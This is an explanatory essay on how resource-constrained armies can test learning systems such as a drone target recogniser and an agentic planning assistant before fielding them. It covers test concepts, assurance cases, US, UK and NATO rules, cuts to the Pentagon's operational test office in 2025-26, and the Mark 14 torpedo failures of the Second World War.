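# How militaries with limited resources can test learning systems before fielding them

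## What does it mean to test a learning system before fielding it?

Armed forces test a weapon before they issue it to troops, to find out what it does, where it fails and whether soldiers can rely on it. They call this test and evaluation. A growing number of military systems learn part of their behaviour from data, instead of having engineers design all of it. These learning systems include planning aids built on language models and drones that pick out targets in camera images. Testing them takes flying hours, test ranges, data and specialists, and most armies have few of these to spare.

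Suppose a supplier offers a small army such a drone. Its learned target recogniser finds armoured vehicles in the video and draws a box around them, and the operator decides whether to attack. The offer is realistic, since *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine. The supplier's brochure gives a promised accuracy of 96 per cent. The army has one range, can borrow some vehicles for a fortnight and can pay for thirty live trials, each a flight against a target on the range. Even if all thirty succeeded, the true failure rate could still be nearly one in ten, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. So the army has to decide what it wants to learn from the flights before it starts them.

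### Two kinds of test and two questions

Developmental testing comes first, while engineers can still change the design. They look for faults and check that the parts meet their technical specifications. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the purposes of developmental testing as describing performance and risk, and informing the engineers and the managers of the purchase. For the drone, it would mean running the recogniser on stored pictures, then on a bench with the real camera, then in flights where the testers control every target.

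Operational testing checks whether typical soldiers do their job better with the drone in conditions as close to war as the army can arrange. These conditions should include glare on the screen and an opposing squad that parks its vehicles under trees.

Testers can verify and validate a system at either stage. Verification means checking whether the supplier built the system to its specification, and validation means checking whether it is fit for its use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for testers to validate in the most realistic environment they can achieve. If the contract requires 95 per cent detection in clear daylight from 200 metres, a drone that achieves this passes verification, but it fails validation if the enemy moves at night.

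The gap between the two is wide for learning systems because their specifications are so hard to write. The autonomy guidebook gives the example of engineers who require that a robot arm "shall not contact objects" and also that it "shall grasp the tool". (Machine-learning engineers have a separate use for the word: their "validation data" are examples on which they tune a model during training. A good score on those is no evidence of fitness for war.)

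### Who tests, who judges and who decides

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three jobs that people often treat as one. Testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria. The third job is deciding whether to field the system, which means weighing that judgement alongside military need, cost and schedule. Someone outside the test organisation usually makes this decision.

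The United States gives these jobs to different offices. Specialist centres such as the Air Force Test Center run developmental tests (National Academies, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, 2023), and operational test agencies run operational tests. A Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), independently oversees operational testing of major weapons, and a separate official decides whether the programme goes ahead.

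Keeping them apart guards against conflicts of interest. The supplier wants a sale, the officer in charge of the purchase wants to keep to the schedule, and the unit needs drones. Even if all three are honest, the thirty flights may end up being flown in fine weather, with vehicles parked in the open. A tester with no stake in the sale can choose harder conditions, and an independent evaluator can set the pass mark before seeing the results. The commander will then know if the drone is weak, and may still field it in an emergency.

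Independent testing also matters for learning systems because a developer who has seen the test pictures can tune the model to them, even unintentionally, and the score then overstates how well the model will do on new data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the developer's data and that the developer never receives. A small army in which the same dozen officers buy, test and decide cannot copy the American offices, but it can photograph vehicles on its own ground and keep the pictures from the supplier. This is probably the cheapest way to make a test more independent.

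### How a model learns

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. To make the recogniser, the supplier instead collects thousands of pictures, and people label each one as a tank, a lorry or nothing. The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer-vision model can have hundreds of millions of them, according to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook.

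At first the parameters are more or less arbitrary and the model's predictions are useless. The training program runs a picture through the model, compares the prediction with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across the whole collection many times. The engineers keep some pictures out of the training and use them to check whether the model can handle pictures it was not trained on.

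Nobody ever writes down what a tank looks like or can read it from the finished parameters. The autonomy guidebook describes a hypothetical driverless vehicle that stops whenever it detects a certain shade of red, because that shade was enough to identify stop signs in training. Testers have to find such shortcuts from the outside, by trying different inputs. Their findings hold for the version they tested, and learning systems differ a good deal in how long they stay unchanged.

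### Four meanings of "the system that was tested"

The simplest version of the drone carries a frozen model, whose parameters change only when the supplier releases a new version. Most military models were frozen when the National Academies reported in 2023. A frozen model typically gives the same answer when it is fed the same picture twice, and the variation comes from weather, sensor noise and lost data. Testers can therefore define exactly which system they tested. It includes the model's parameters, the camera, the processor, the confidence level at which a box appears on the screen and the instructions to the crew. The Department of Defense manual tells evaluators to consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model to run on different hardware. A supplier could well demonstrate the full model on a workstation and ship a compressed one in the drone, and tests of the full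 model would then be poor evidence about the compressed one.

Six months later the supplier offers version 2, retrained on pictures from a recent war. The model is still frozen between releases, but the army's flights tested version 1. The AI guidebook warns that every retraining changes performance, and that in general nobody can predict how or by how much. Training twice on identical data can even produce two different models. Version 2 might now find tanks in snow but start marking tractors as tanks. The old results give the army some reason to expect similar behaviour, and a list of things to try again in what testers call a regression test.

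With online learning there are no separate releases to test, because the model updates its own parameters in use. Two hundred drones that left the factory identical would differ after a month with different platoons. The autonomy guidebook calls this dynamic learning and describes it as not yet widespread. It says test results then provide "only a snapshot". In its example, a vehicle that has got stuck on fallen branches learns to avoid brown surfaces, and testers must work out how that affects its driving on other brown ground. The guidebook also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new experience replaces nearly all of the original training. The army tested the recogniser only as it was on the day. To learn anything about how it will perform a month later, the army would also have to test how it changes, for instance by feeding it a run of misleading experience, and thirty flights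 would be too few for that.

The last case is easy to miss because the parameters may never change. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and a memory to work towards a goal over many steps. Suppose the supplier adds one as a planning assistant, which reads the drones' reports and proposes where to search next. It keeps notes from earlier missions and draws on them later. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with this kind of memory, called retained state, is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. A false report that enters the notes on Monday can distort Thursday's plan even though the version number is the same. The system that was tested was the model, the tools and the memory as it stood during the test, which may well have been empty. Crews could wipe the memory before each mission to get back close to the tested condition,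 but the assistant could then no longer draw on what it had noted in earlier missions.

The Pentagon is already moving to field such agents. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing, but Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken the assumptions behind established test methods.

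A small army with only thirty test flights has good reason to insist on a frozen model, one that does not change after testing, and to forbid unannounced updates in the contract. Test results for any other kind of model start to go out of date with the first mission. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page, calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". That may describe where large programmes are heading, but it would be bad advice for a small army.

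### Where the drone is supposed to work

The operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars, is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, including place, weather, targets, jamming and task. For the drone, it might specify flight in daylight without fog, at 80 to 200 metres, over farmland and villages without snow. The targets might be three named types of armoured vehicle, in the open or under light cover. Satellite navigation might be jammed, but the video link would have to work. The recogniser would mark targets and never attack by itself. Crews need to know that the system is untested outside these conditions.

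Older weapons have a similar set of limits called the performance envelope, such as an aircraft's range of altitudes, speeds and permitted weather. The Department of Defense explains in its AI guidebook that behaviour inside the envelope generally changes smoothly, so a few test points can stand for the conditions between them. But many learned models can perform unacceptably at scattered points well inside the boundary. Writing down a domain therefore limits what the army claims for the drone, but doesn't show that the drone works everywhere within those limits.

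Limiting the conditions in which the drone may fly makes testing more manageable. Weather, terrain, passing traffic and enemy behaviour could combine in billions or trillions of ways, according to the autonomy guidebook. Excluding snow and night costs nothing and lets the army concentrate its thirty flights on the remaining conditions, provided it really will keep the drone on the ground in snow and at night.

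Soldiers do not always respect such limits, often for good reasons. American operators worked out how to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. A crew that flies the drone in snow is improvising similarly, but the recogniser may keep drawing boxes with nothing on the screen to show that it wasn't tested in those conditions.

### An assurance case for the drone

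An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that the evidence supports the claim. The claim needs to be more specific than "the drone is reliable". A usable claim would be that, inside the stated domain, version 1 of the recogniser marks a target vehicle on at least eight passes in ten and wrongly marks fewer than one civilian vehicle in fifty, when used on the drone as delivered and with a normally trained crew.

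The thirty flights provide the evidence for the first half. They are spread over different times of day, types of ground and types of vehicle, and ordinary crews fly them while a small opposing team hides the vehicles however it likes. The flights will pass over too few buses and tractors to settle the second half, so the army can also run the recogniser on a couple of thousand of its own photographs, most of them of civilian traffic. The supplier's test records can go into the file too, but with less weight, because the supplier chose the tests.

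The argument has to include reasons why results from a training range in June should hold near the border in October. The reasons might be that technicians have checked that the parameters on the delivered drones match those on the tested one, that the test flights covered the whole domain, including the difficult conditions, and that the borrowed vehicles look like the enemy's in the features that affect recognition.

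That last step is weak because nobody knows which respects those are. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook advises writing such objections, which it calls "defeaters", into the case along with any answers to them. Here the army might use five flights to test whether detection drops sharply on vehicles with altered outlines. If it does, the army has to narrow the claim.

Richard and colleagues are mainly concerned with cases where claims and evidence are both present but no sound argument connects them, which gives an appearance of assurance. For example, a team might file thirty completed flight sheets behind a brochure with a claim of 96 per cent, without explaining how the flights support that figure.

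### What a resource-constrained army is short of

A shortage of money limits the number of live trials, since each one uses up flying hours, range days, crew time and sometimes the drone. Other shortages are harder to fix with money. The US Department of Defense, the richest military in the world, describes its test infrastructure as outdated and its ranges as lacking the tools to evaluate autonomous behaviour. It has testers with no experience of autonomy and autonomy experts with no experience of military testing, and a small army may have neither. Large, representative datasets are also hard to get, especially for combat against foreign adversaries.

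Also scarce are people who know the enemy well enough to jam, hide and deceive as it would in a test. Time can be short as well, since an army at war may have only weeks to decide whether to field a system, and the supplier may replace the version being tested before a long test ends.

One shortage can make another worse. An army with open land and plenty of conscripts might be able to fly cheap trials all summer but have nobody who can design them. Another might have good statisticians but no vehicle that resembles the enemy's.

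Access to the supplier's model is the item most open to negotiation. If the army's engineers have the model, they can run it on thousands of stored pictures overnight, and a description of the training data would let them see at once that it contained no snow. Without either, they must use up flights to find such weaknesses. Under the Department of Defense manual, test organisations work with programme managers to write access to training data, trained parameters and training methods into contracts, and the AI guidebook cautions that traditional data rights might not routinely cover these. A buyer of two hundred drones has much less leverage than the Pentagon, and it has most of that leverage before it signs the contract.

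## What do the rules require, and who has the means to meet them?

A small army can draw on test rules for AI and autonomy that the United States has already published. They are long, detailed and free for anyone to read. They bind only the American forces, and some are not binding at all. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, distinguish instructions and manuals, which set out what testers must do, from guidebooks, which explain how to do it.

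### American duties and American advice

The main rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once switched on, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. Both need "rigorous" checks of their hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. These tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that failures will be rare and limited. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator.

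The directive sets no numerical threshold for sufficient confidence. Officials have to judge how much testing is enough for each weapon, which might be thirty flights for one and more than three thousand for another. That is reasonable in a rule that covers everything from guided missiles to armed boats, but a small army that copied the wording into its own regulations would still have to decide how much to test.

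Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The Pentagon's head of policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first decision and the head of acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects, and some non-lethal systems aimed at equipment. Exempt weapons still need testing, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Officials are also supposed to record why the exemption applies.

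The small army's drone would not need the senior review under these rules. If it carried a warhead, it would count as semi-autonomous because the operator decides whether to attack. The directive would not cover an unarmed drone or the planning assistant, because neither is a weapon. Excluding the unarmed drone is odd, because if its software mislabels a bus as a military target, the error can still lead to an artillery strike on the bus.

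The boundary between the two classes of weapon is also unclear in places. An operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* describes a swarm of drones sent after such a formation, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Testers need an answer because finding stray tanks among farm vehicles is much harder than finding a column on a road.

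Two documents from December 2024 deal with operational testing. Instruction 5000.98, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets the general policy for all the department's systems. Manual 5000.101, the source of the rule on independent test data, applies it to AI and autonomy, in weapons and in anything else. (Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives enemy fire and what a weapon does to its target.)

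Much of the manual is compulsory. Testers must evaluate the model inside the complete system, together with its crew, and must work out the consequences of its possible errors. They "may" also test the model on its own. The independent test set must contain new kinds of examples as well as familiar ones, and should grow over time. For the drone, this would mean adding photographs of vehicles under netting or behind smoke as the enemy starts to use such cover.

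But the Department of Defense left two large areas out of the manual. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The other is generative AI, which includes language models. The department says it will extend the manual when test procedures for these areas mature. The recogniser learned from labelled pictures, so it is the kind of system the manual was written for. The planning assistant is built on a language model, so neither the manual nor the weapons directive covers it.

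The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing are advice, though the autonomy guidebook (Department of Defense, 2025) devotes a chapter to the directives and instructions that do bind its readers. The stated purpose of the department's AI guidebook is to support testers. Firm rules may be premature, since the department's own office for developmental testing describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

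All of these documents appear to be in force in early December 2026, but a new version of the weapons directive is overdue. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it. No new version seems to be public yet, so the 2023 version is still the one to consult.

### What a weapons lawyer needs from the testers

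American policy binds only American forces, but most countries have a legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state that has joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty covers weapons that a state buys as well as those it develops, so a small army cannot leave the review to the supplier's government. Britain and Estonia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon lawyers review new weapons anyway, and under Directive 3000.09 the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates the legal review of those that need senior approval.

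The lawyers need the testers' results to apply the Protocol, which forbids attacks with weapons that an armed force cannot direct at a specific military objective. To judge an artillery shell, a lawyer can look at how far rounds land from the aiming point. For the recogniser, the nearest equivalent is how often it marks a bus as a tank, in which conditions, and how often the operator notices the mistake. The brochure's figure of 96 per cent is no help, because it does not even show whether the other 4 per cent were tanks that the recogniser missed or buses that it marked as tanks. Only the second kind of error puts civilians in danger directly.

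Article 36 does not specify what tests a review must include or whether a retrained model needs a new review, and states need not publish their reviews. A lawyer with no engineer to consult could approve a system after reading only the supplier's documents, and few outsiders would know. For a small army, the duty is probably more useful as grounds for requesting tests and data. An officer who wants range time or test records can point out that the army cannot lawfully complete the purchase without a review, and that the reviewer needs data.

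### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rulebook on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It is broader than the American directive because it covers AI throughout defence, including systems that are not weapons, so it would apply to the planning assistant. Like other Joint Service Publications, it distinguishes what staff must do from what they should do. It makes senior officers in each part of defence responsible for AI. It treats testing as one part of an assurance process that runs from design to disposal, and it sets no universal pass mark either.

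British practice puts more weight on written argument. Defence Standard 00-56, the ministry's general safety standard for equipment, requires contractors to produce a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety.

Even Britain may struggle to find the means to meet the rules. A private company, QinetiQ, runs many of the country's test ranges under a contract that dates from 2003. To speed up buying, the government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review set a target of three months for contracts that exploit new commercial technology. A team on that schedule could not test a drone in both summer and winter.

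NATO asks for less than either country. In 2021, its members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. The reliability principle, worded very similarly to the Pentagon's ethical principles, calls for AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. It does not specify a number of trials, and each member decides what to field. NATO's technical standards can help an army check that a drone's radio works with its allies' equipment, but not whether the drone's recogniser is good enough.

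### The push for speed in 2026

The American rules date from when the Pentagon's leaders presented testing as a condition for adopting AI. But in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that emphasizes speed. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, describes military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

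The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive requirements that are not in statute. Hegseth said in a speech that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

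Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons, and the board cannot waive that. But Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 are the department's own policies, so the board appears able to waive much of what they add, including the manual's rules on test data. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

The strategy also sets a target of putting the most advanced commercial AI models on military networks within 30 days of their public release, and the department is to treat this speed as a primary criterion when it buys models. Many of these models are generative systems of the kind that the operational test manual leaves out, so the Pentagon has set its tightest deadline for the systems on which its testers have the least guidance. A month might be enough to run a prepared set of questions through a model, but it is hardly enough to find out whether staff officers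 plan better with it, and by then the next version may be on its way.

The strategy proposes replacing long trials with continuous experiments in the field and feedback from users within days. Users will report a program that crashes or a display they cannot read. They are less likely to report a tank that the recogniser never marked, because nothing on the screen shows that it was missed. Finding such misses requires knowing where the vehicles were, which usually takes a planned test.

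NSPM-11, the June memorandum, is just as urgent, but its demands for assurance are more explicit. The White House wants the most advanced models available "without delay", but also wants them to be rigorously tested, reliable, robust and controllable. Intelligence and defence officials had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for AI in national security. A plan for computing facilities was to include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

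The memorandum requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it, without the government's knowledge and approval. A small army could use the same requirement as a contract clause to guard against unannounced updates.

Some members of Congress want to take the testing duties out of the board's control. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill in June that would write the directive's review process into law, along with criteria for testing. It would also set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would make DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent overseer of operational testing, responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against an adapting enemy, though the office had lost a large part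 of its staff by June.

### How the Pentagon made its own testers scarce

In a memo of 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any function that was redundant or that the law did not require, and to cut its civilian workforce. He said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that managed its test data. The department has since referred to an internal review of redundancies and inefficiencies. In August 2026 Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter from members of the Senate and House armed services committees, who complained that the department had shown them no analysis to justify the decision.

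Congress's audit agency examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which appeared at the end of June. The civilian posts that GAO lists for each part of the office fell by two thirds within a month and then partly recovered:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
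| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources give different figures for the size of the old office. News reports in 2025 gave it 94 staff, while the congressional letter cites 126 authorised civilian posts, a figure from GAO's audit. The 94 were people in post, whereas the 126 included any vacancies. The table's total of 89 is closer to the number of people at work, although GAO's heading for it also refers to authorised positions. Both the letter and the table show 30 civilian posts remaining in June 2025, a cut of 76 per cent from 126 or 66 per cent from 89. The letter does not mention the later rise to 45.

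The budget was also cut after the memo, by almost 80 per cent according to the letter, and by two thirds in the Pentagon's 2026 budget request according to the Arms Control Association.

DOT&E also cut the list of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found several reasons for this, so the layoffs may not explain all of it. Even with the shorter list, each official has more to do. In May 2025 the four warfare divisions had 62 posts for 265 programmes, or about four programmes per post. A month later they had 17 posts, or about ten programmes per post for the list of 173. In January 2026 they had 28 posts, which was still about six programmes per post. The land warfare division, which would presumably deal with a drone that hunts armoured vehicles, has recovered least.

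The officials who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when work under the support contract stopped, and they had less secure office space for handling classified programmes. They believe these changes make it more likely that weapons will reach troops with shortcomings that nobody has documented. The loss of data access is on record, but the increased risk is the judgement of people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. It does not prove that a faulty weapon has reached troops, though a missed fault could take years to appear.

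The cuts left the Pentagon with fewer people who can read a test plan and notice that every flight is in good weather. They did not reduce ranges or flying hours, and the services still run their own operational tests, with DOT&E approving the plans for programmes on its list. A small army might never have had such reviewers, but the richest military in the world had them and decided it could manage with fewer.

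Learning systems could be among the first to escape oversight by the remaining staff. New technology often enters the forces through the Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding. According to the congressional letter, which draws on GAO, roughly 110 programmes are on this route, and DOT&E was overseeing 15 of them in February 2026. DOT&E officials worry that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

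Another complaint in the letter is that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had all disappeared from its website by the end of July. The loss also matters to foreign armies considering American weapons, because the reports gave them a free assessment from an office with nothing to sell.

### The case for testing less

Hegseth's argument deserves an answer because delaying a useful system also leads to deaths. If a drone that finds enemy guns would save ten soldiers a week, more than a hundred would die during a three-month test, so the test is worthwhile only if it prevents something worse. A commercial model may also be obsolete by the time an army approves it after a year of trials. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, made a similar point about the rules in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that a policy on this technology can be out of date six months after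 its adoption.

For learning systems, the burden of some test rules outweighs their benefit. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon revise its safety policies for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, many of which have no crew on board. Crashing an uncrewed system on the range may still be expensive, but it does not kill a pilot, so testers could accept more crashes and learn faster. In December 2025, GAO found that the department's test policies often failed to reflect leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing in quick rounds. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026, according to Senator Warren's office.

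None of this is a strong argument for cutting DOT&E's staff. The office must still approve test plans for the programmes on its list, and an official with ten plans to read instead of four will either take longer to get through them or read each one less carefully. If the department wanted speed, it could have kept the staff and set them a deadline.

Former officials disagree about how much harm to expect. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon under President Biden, told NOTUS that the coming revision did not worry him very much, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. His reasoning has some merit, since soldiers have every reason to reject a weapon that fails them, but they can do so only if they know that it fails. Horowitz was talking about the directive. A former Trump administration official was much more pessimistic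 about DOT&E, and doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could carry out the tasks that the law gives the office, according to a remark quoted in the congressional letter.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that the Pentagon will change its policy before anyone has thought through the consequences. The worry is fair, but the critics have not yet shown what harm the cuts have done, nor has the department shown what benefit they have brought. A reasonable guess is that the damage will be small for familiar weapons, because the services' own testers know what to look for, and larger for learning systems, because few people know what to look for in them.

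### What smaller forces have

A country as small as Estonia cannot afford anything like the old DOT&E, however much its ministers care about testing. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and plans to spend more than 5 per cent of its national income on defence in 2026, a larger share than the United States, but that comes to only roughly €2.4 billion. The $300 million a year that Hegseth promised in his memo to save on one oversight office would be about a tenth of Estonia's whole defence budget.

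The Estonian Centre for Defence Investments handles most procurement for Estonia's armed forces. Estonia has no large independent test office to check the agency's judgement, and in a small country the engineers who understand a system may well know the people who sell it. Estonia hosts part of NATO's network of test centres for new technology, but it still needs staff to plan trials and interpret the results.

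In other respects Estonia is better placed to run tests than it appears. It has snow, forest, fog and short winter days, which a desert range in the American south-west lacks. It trains conscripts every year, so typical users are easy to find. Its annual Spring Storm exercise brings thousands of soldiers together with an opposing force, and a few drones could fly there at little extra cost. This would come closer to operational testing than a supplier's demonstration in a field, although it would not be a controlled test and someone would have to record where every vehicle was.

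Many countries have much less than this. In 2024 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) took part in regional consultations on military AI with governments from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and elsewhere. Some states were developing military AI, while others expected mainly to import it, and a shortage of technical knowledge was a recurring concern. The shortage affects importers even before testing, because a ministry without a machine-learning engineer may not know what to ask the supplier for.

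Importers cannot count on the seller's government to give them test results. Directive 3000.09 requires American sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be approved under the rules on technology security and foreign disclosure. It does not entitle the buyer to the test results, so a government that wants them has to negotiate for them.

The American documents can save such a ministry a lot of work. Its lawyers could copy the rule about independent test data into a contract, and its officers could use the directive's display requirements as a checklist. The directive requires that crews can easily understand the display, see the system's state, and switch functions on and off by a clear procedure, all of which the ministry could check with ten conscripts and a borrowed drone.

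The manual's staffing is harder to copy. It is written for a test agency that employs statisticians, data managers and specialists in how humans work with machines. A small army will not hire all of these people for two hundred drones. But a country with a conscript reserve may already have reservists with some of these skills, who work as software developers, university statisticians or engineers in civilian life. The army could call up four of them for the fortnight when it has the range and the vehicles, to help plan the thirty flights and analyse the results. None of them would have to answer to the officer who wants to buy the drone.

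## What has happened when weapons were fielded with too little testing?

Armed forces have often fielded weapons after too little testing, and official inquiries have reconstructed a few of these cases in detail. The weapons in the best-documented cases did not learn from data, but their testers were short of money, time and realistic targets, as small armies are today. The inquiries show which tests they left out and sometimes how little those tests would have cost.

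### A torpedo too expensive to fire

The United States entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that often failed to sink its targets, and the Navy took almost two years of war to find out why.

The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, began designing the Mark 14 in 1930, together with one torpedo for aircraft and another for destroyers. It had a research and development budget of about $50,000 a year and spent $200,000 on all three, according to the Naval Undersea Museum. The destroyer version cost $10,000 each, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official wartime history of the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for Newport. At that price, blowing up five torpedoes a year would have used up the development budget.

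Newport therefore tested the Mark 14 almost entirely with exercise heads, which held liquid instead of explosive. At the end of a run, the head expelled the liquid and the torpedo floated up, so testers could collect and reuse it. Cox (2017), the director of the Navy's history office, explains in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. The reasons were the cost, the small budget and the fact that American factories could not make enough torpedoes.

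The first fault was that the torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its crew set it. It measured depth by water pressure, and the designers had moved the depth gear to a spot where it did not respond properly. The Bureau had also made the warhead heavier in several steps without making the exercise head heavier to match. Newport checked the depth of its test runs with a recorder inside the torpedo, but the recorder also worked by water pressure and was also badly placed, so it made the same error as the depth gear. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets as a separate check. Nets drift in a current, however, and when the nets and the recorder disagreed, the testers believed the recorder.

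The fleet got a warning in 1938, when destroyers on exercise off Coronado, California, found that half of their torpedoes malfunctioned. Many came up with mud on their heads, a sign that they had hit the bottom in 90 feet of water. The Bureau sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling than to the mud.

The second fault was in the exploder, the device that sets off the warhead. The Mark 6 exploder reacted to the change in the earth's magnetic field near a steel hull, so that the torpedo could explode under the keel, where a ship had no armour. In May 1926 Newport sank an old submarine in a test of the device. The official history mentions only this success, but The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* describes another shot that year, which passed under the hull without exploding. Newport did no more destructive tests of the magnetic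 exploder before the war. It ran most of its other tests at a single magnetic latitude, although the earth's field is different in much of the Pacific.

Secrecy made the shortage of tests worse. Until 1941 the Bureau gave the fleet a dummy exploder without the magnetic feature, to hide the idea from foreign navies, several of which already had magnetic exploders. Crews on exercise routinely fired torpedoes under ships to avoid damage. With the real exploder, these shots would have given the Bureau many more tests. In 1939 a visiting physicist found four causes of premature explosions in about a week and reported that Newport's engineers were not testing the device properly.

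The third fault was in the mechanism meant to set off the warhead on impact. A spring drove a firing pin into a cap, at right angles to the torpedo's direction of travel. In a square hit, the torpedo stopped so violently that friction held the pin back or the shock bent its guides. Glancing hits worked better, so a well-aimed torpedo was more likely to be a dud. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring. Then the Navy made its torpedoes faster, which cancelled the improvement, and apparently nobody repeated the test at the higher speed.

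### A fishing net and a steel plate

The first complaints came from submarine skippers. On 24 December 1941 the captain of the *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit none. The Bureau blamed the skippers, and the Navy removed several from command. By June 1942 submarines of the Pacific Fleet had fired more than 800 torpedoes with very little result. At the price of the destroyer version, those torpedoes were worth about $8 million, forty times what Newport had spent developing all three types.

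That month Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, the new submarine commander in the south-west Pacific, ran his own test without the Bureau's approval. His crews hung a fishing net in a bay at Albany, Australia, and fired torpedoes at it from 850 yards, according to the Naval Submarine League. One torpedo, set for ten feet, cut the net at 25 feet. According to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, the Bureau rejected the results because of the way the torpedoes were balanced. Lockwood had the exercise head modified to meet the objection, ran the test again and got much the same result. On 1 August the Bureau confirmed the error, and crews could then correct for it when they set the depth.

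Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, a fault in their magnetic exploders became clear. The torpedoes entered a ship's magnetic field some way short of the hull, and many now exploded too early. In April 1943 the *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit but exploded before reaching their targets. Nobody could count such failures reliably, because a premature explosion can look like a hit through a periscope. Submariners thought that about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2 per cent. In June Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his crews to switch off the magnetic feature.

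The torpedoes now depended on the firing pin, and the duds became obvious. In July the *Tinosa* crippled one of the largest tankers afloat, then hit it repeatedly without an explosion. Her captain took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where an inspection found nothing wrong with it. Lockwood's men fired two live torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii and took apart the one that failed to explode. They then dropped ten dummy warheads with real exploders 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven failed. A lighter pin solved the problem, and the first submarine with a full load of modified torpedoes sailed on 30 September. The Navy took 21 months of war to isolate all three defects, according to the historian Clay Blair, quoted in Zimmerman (2013).

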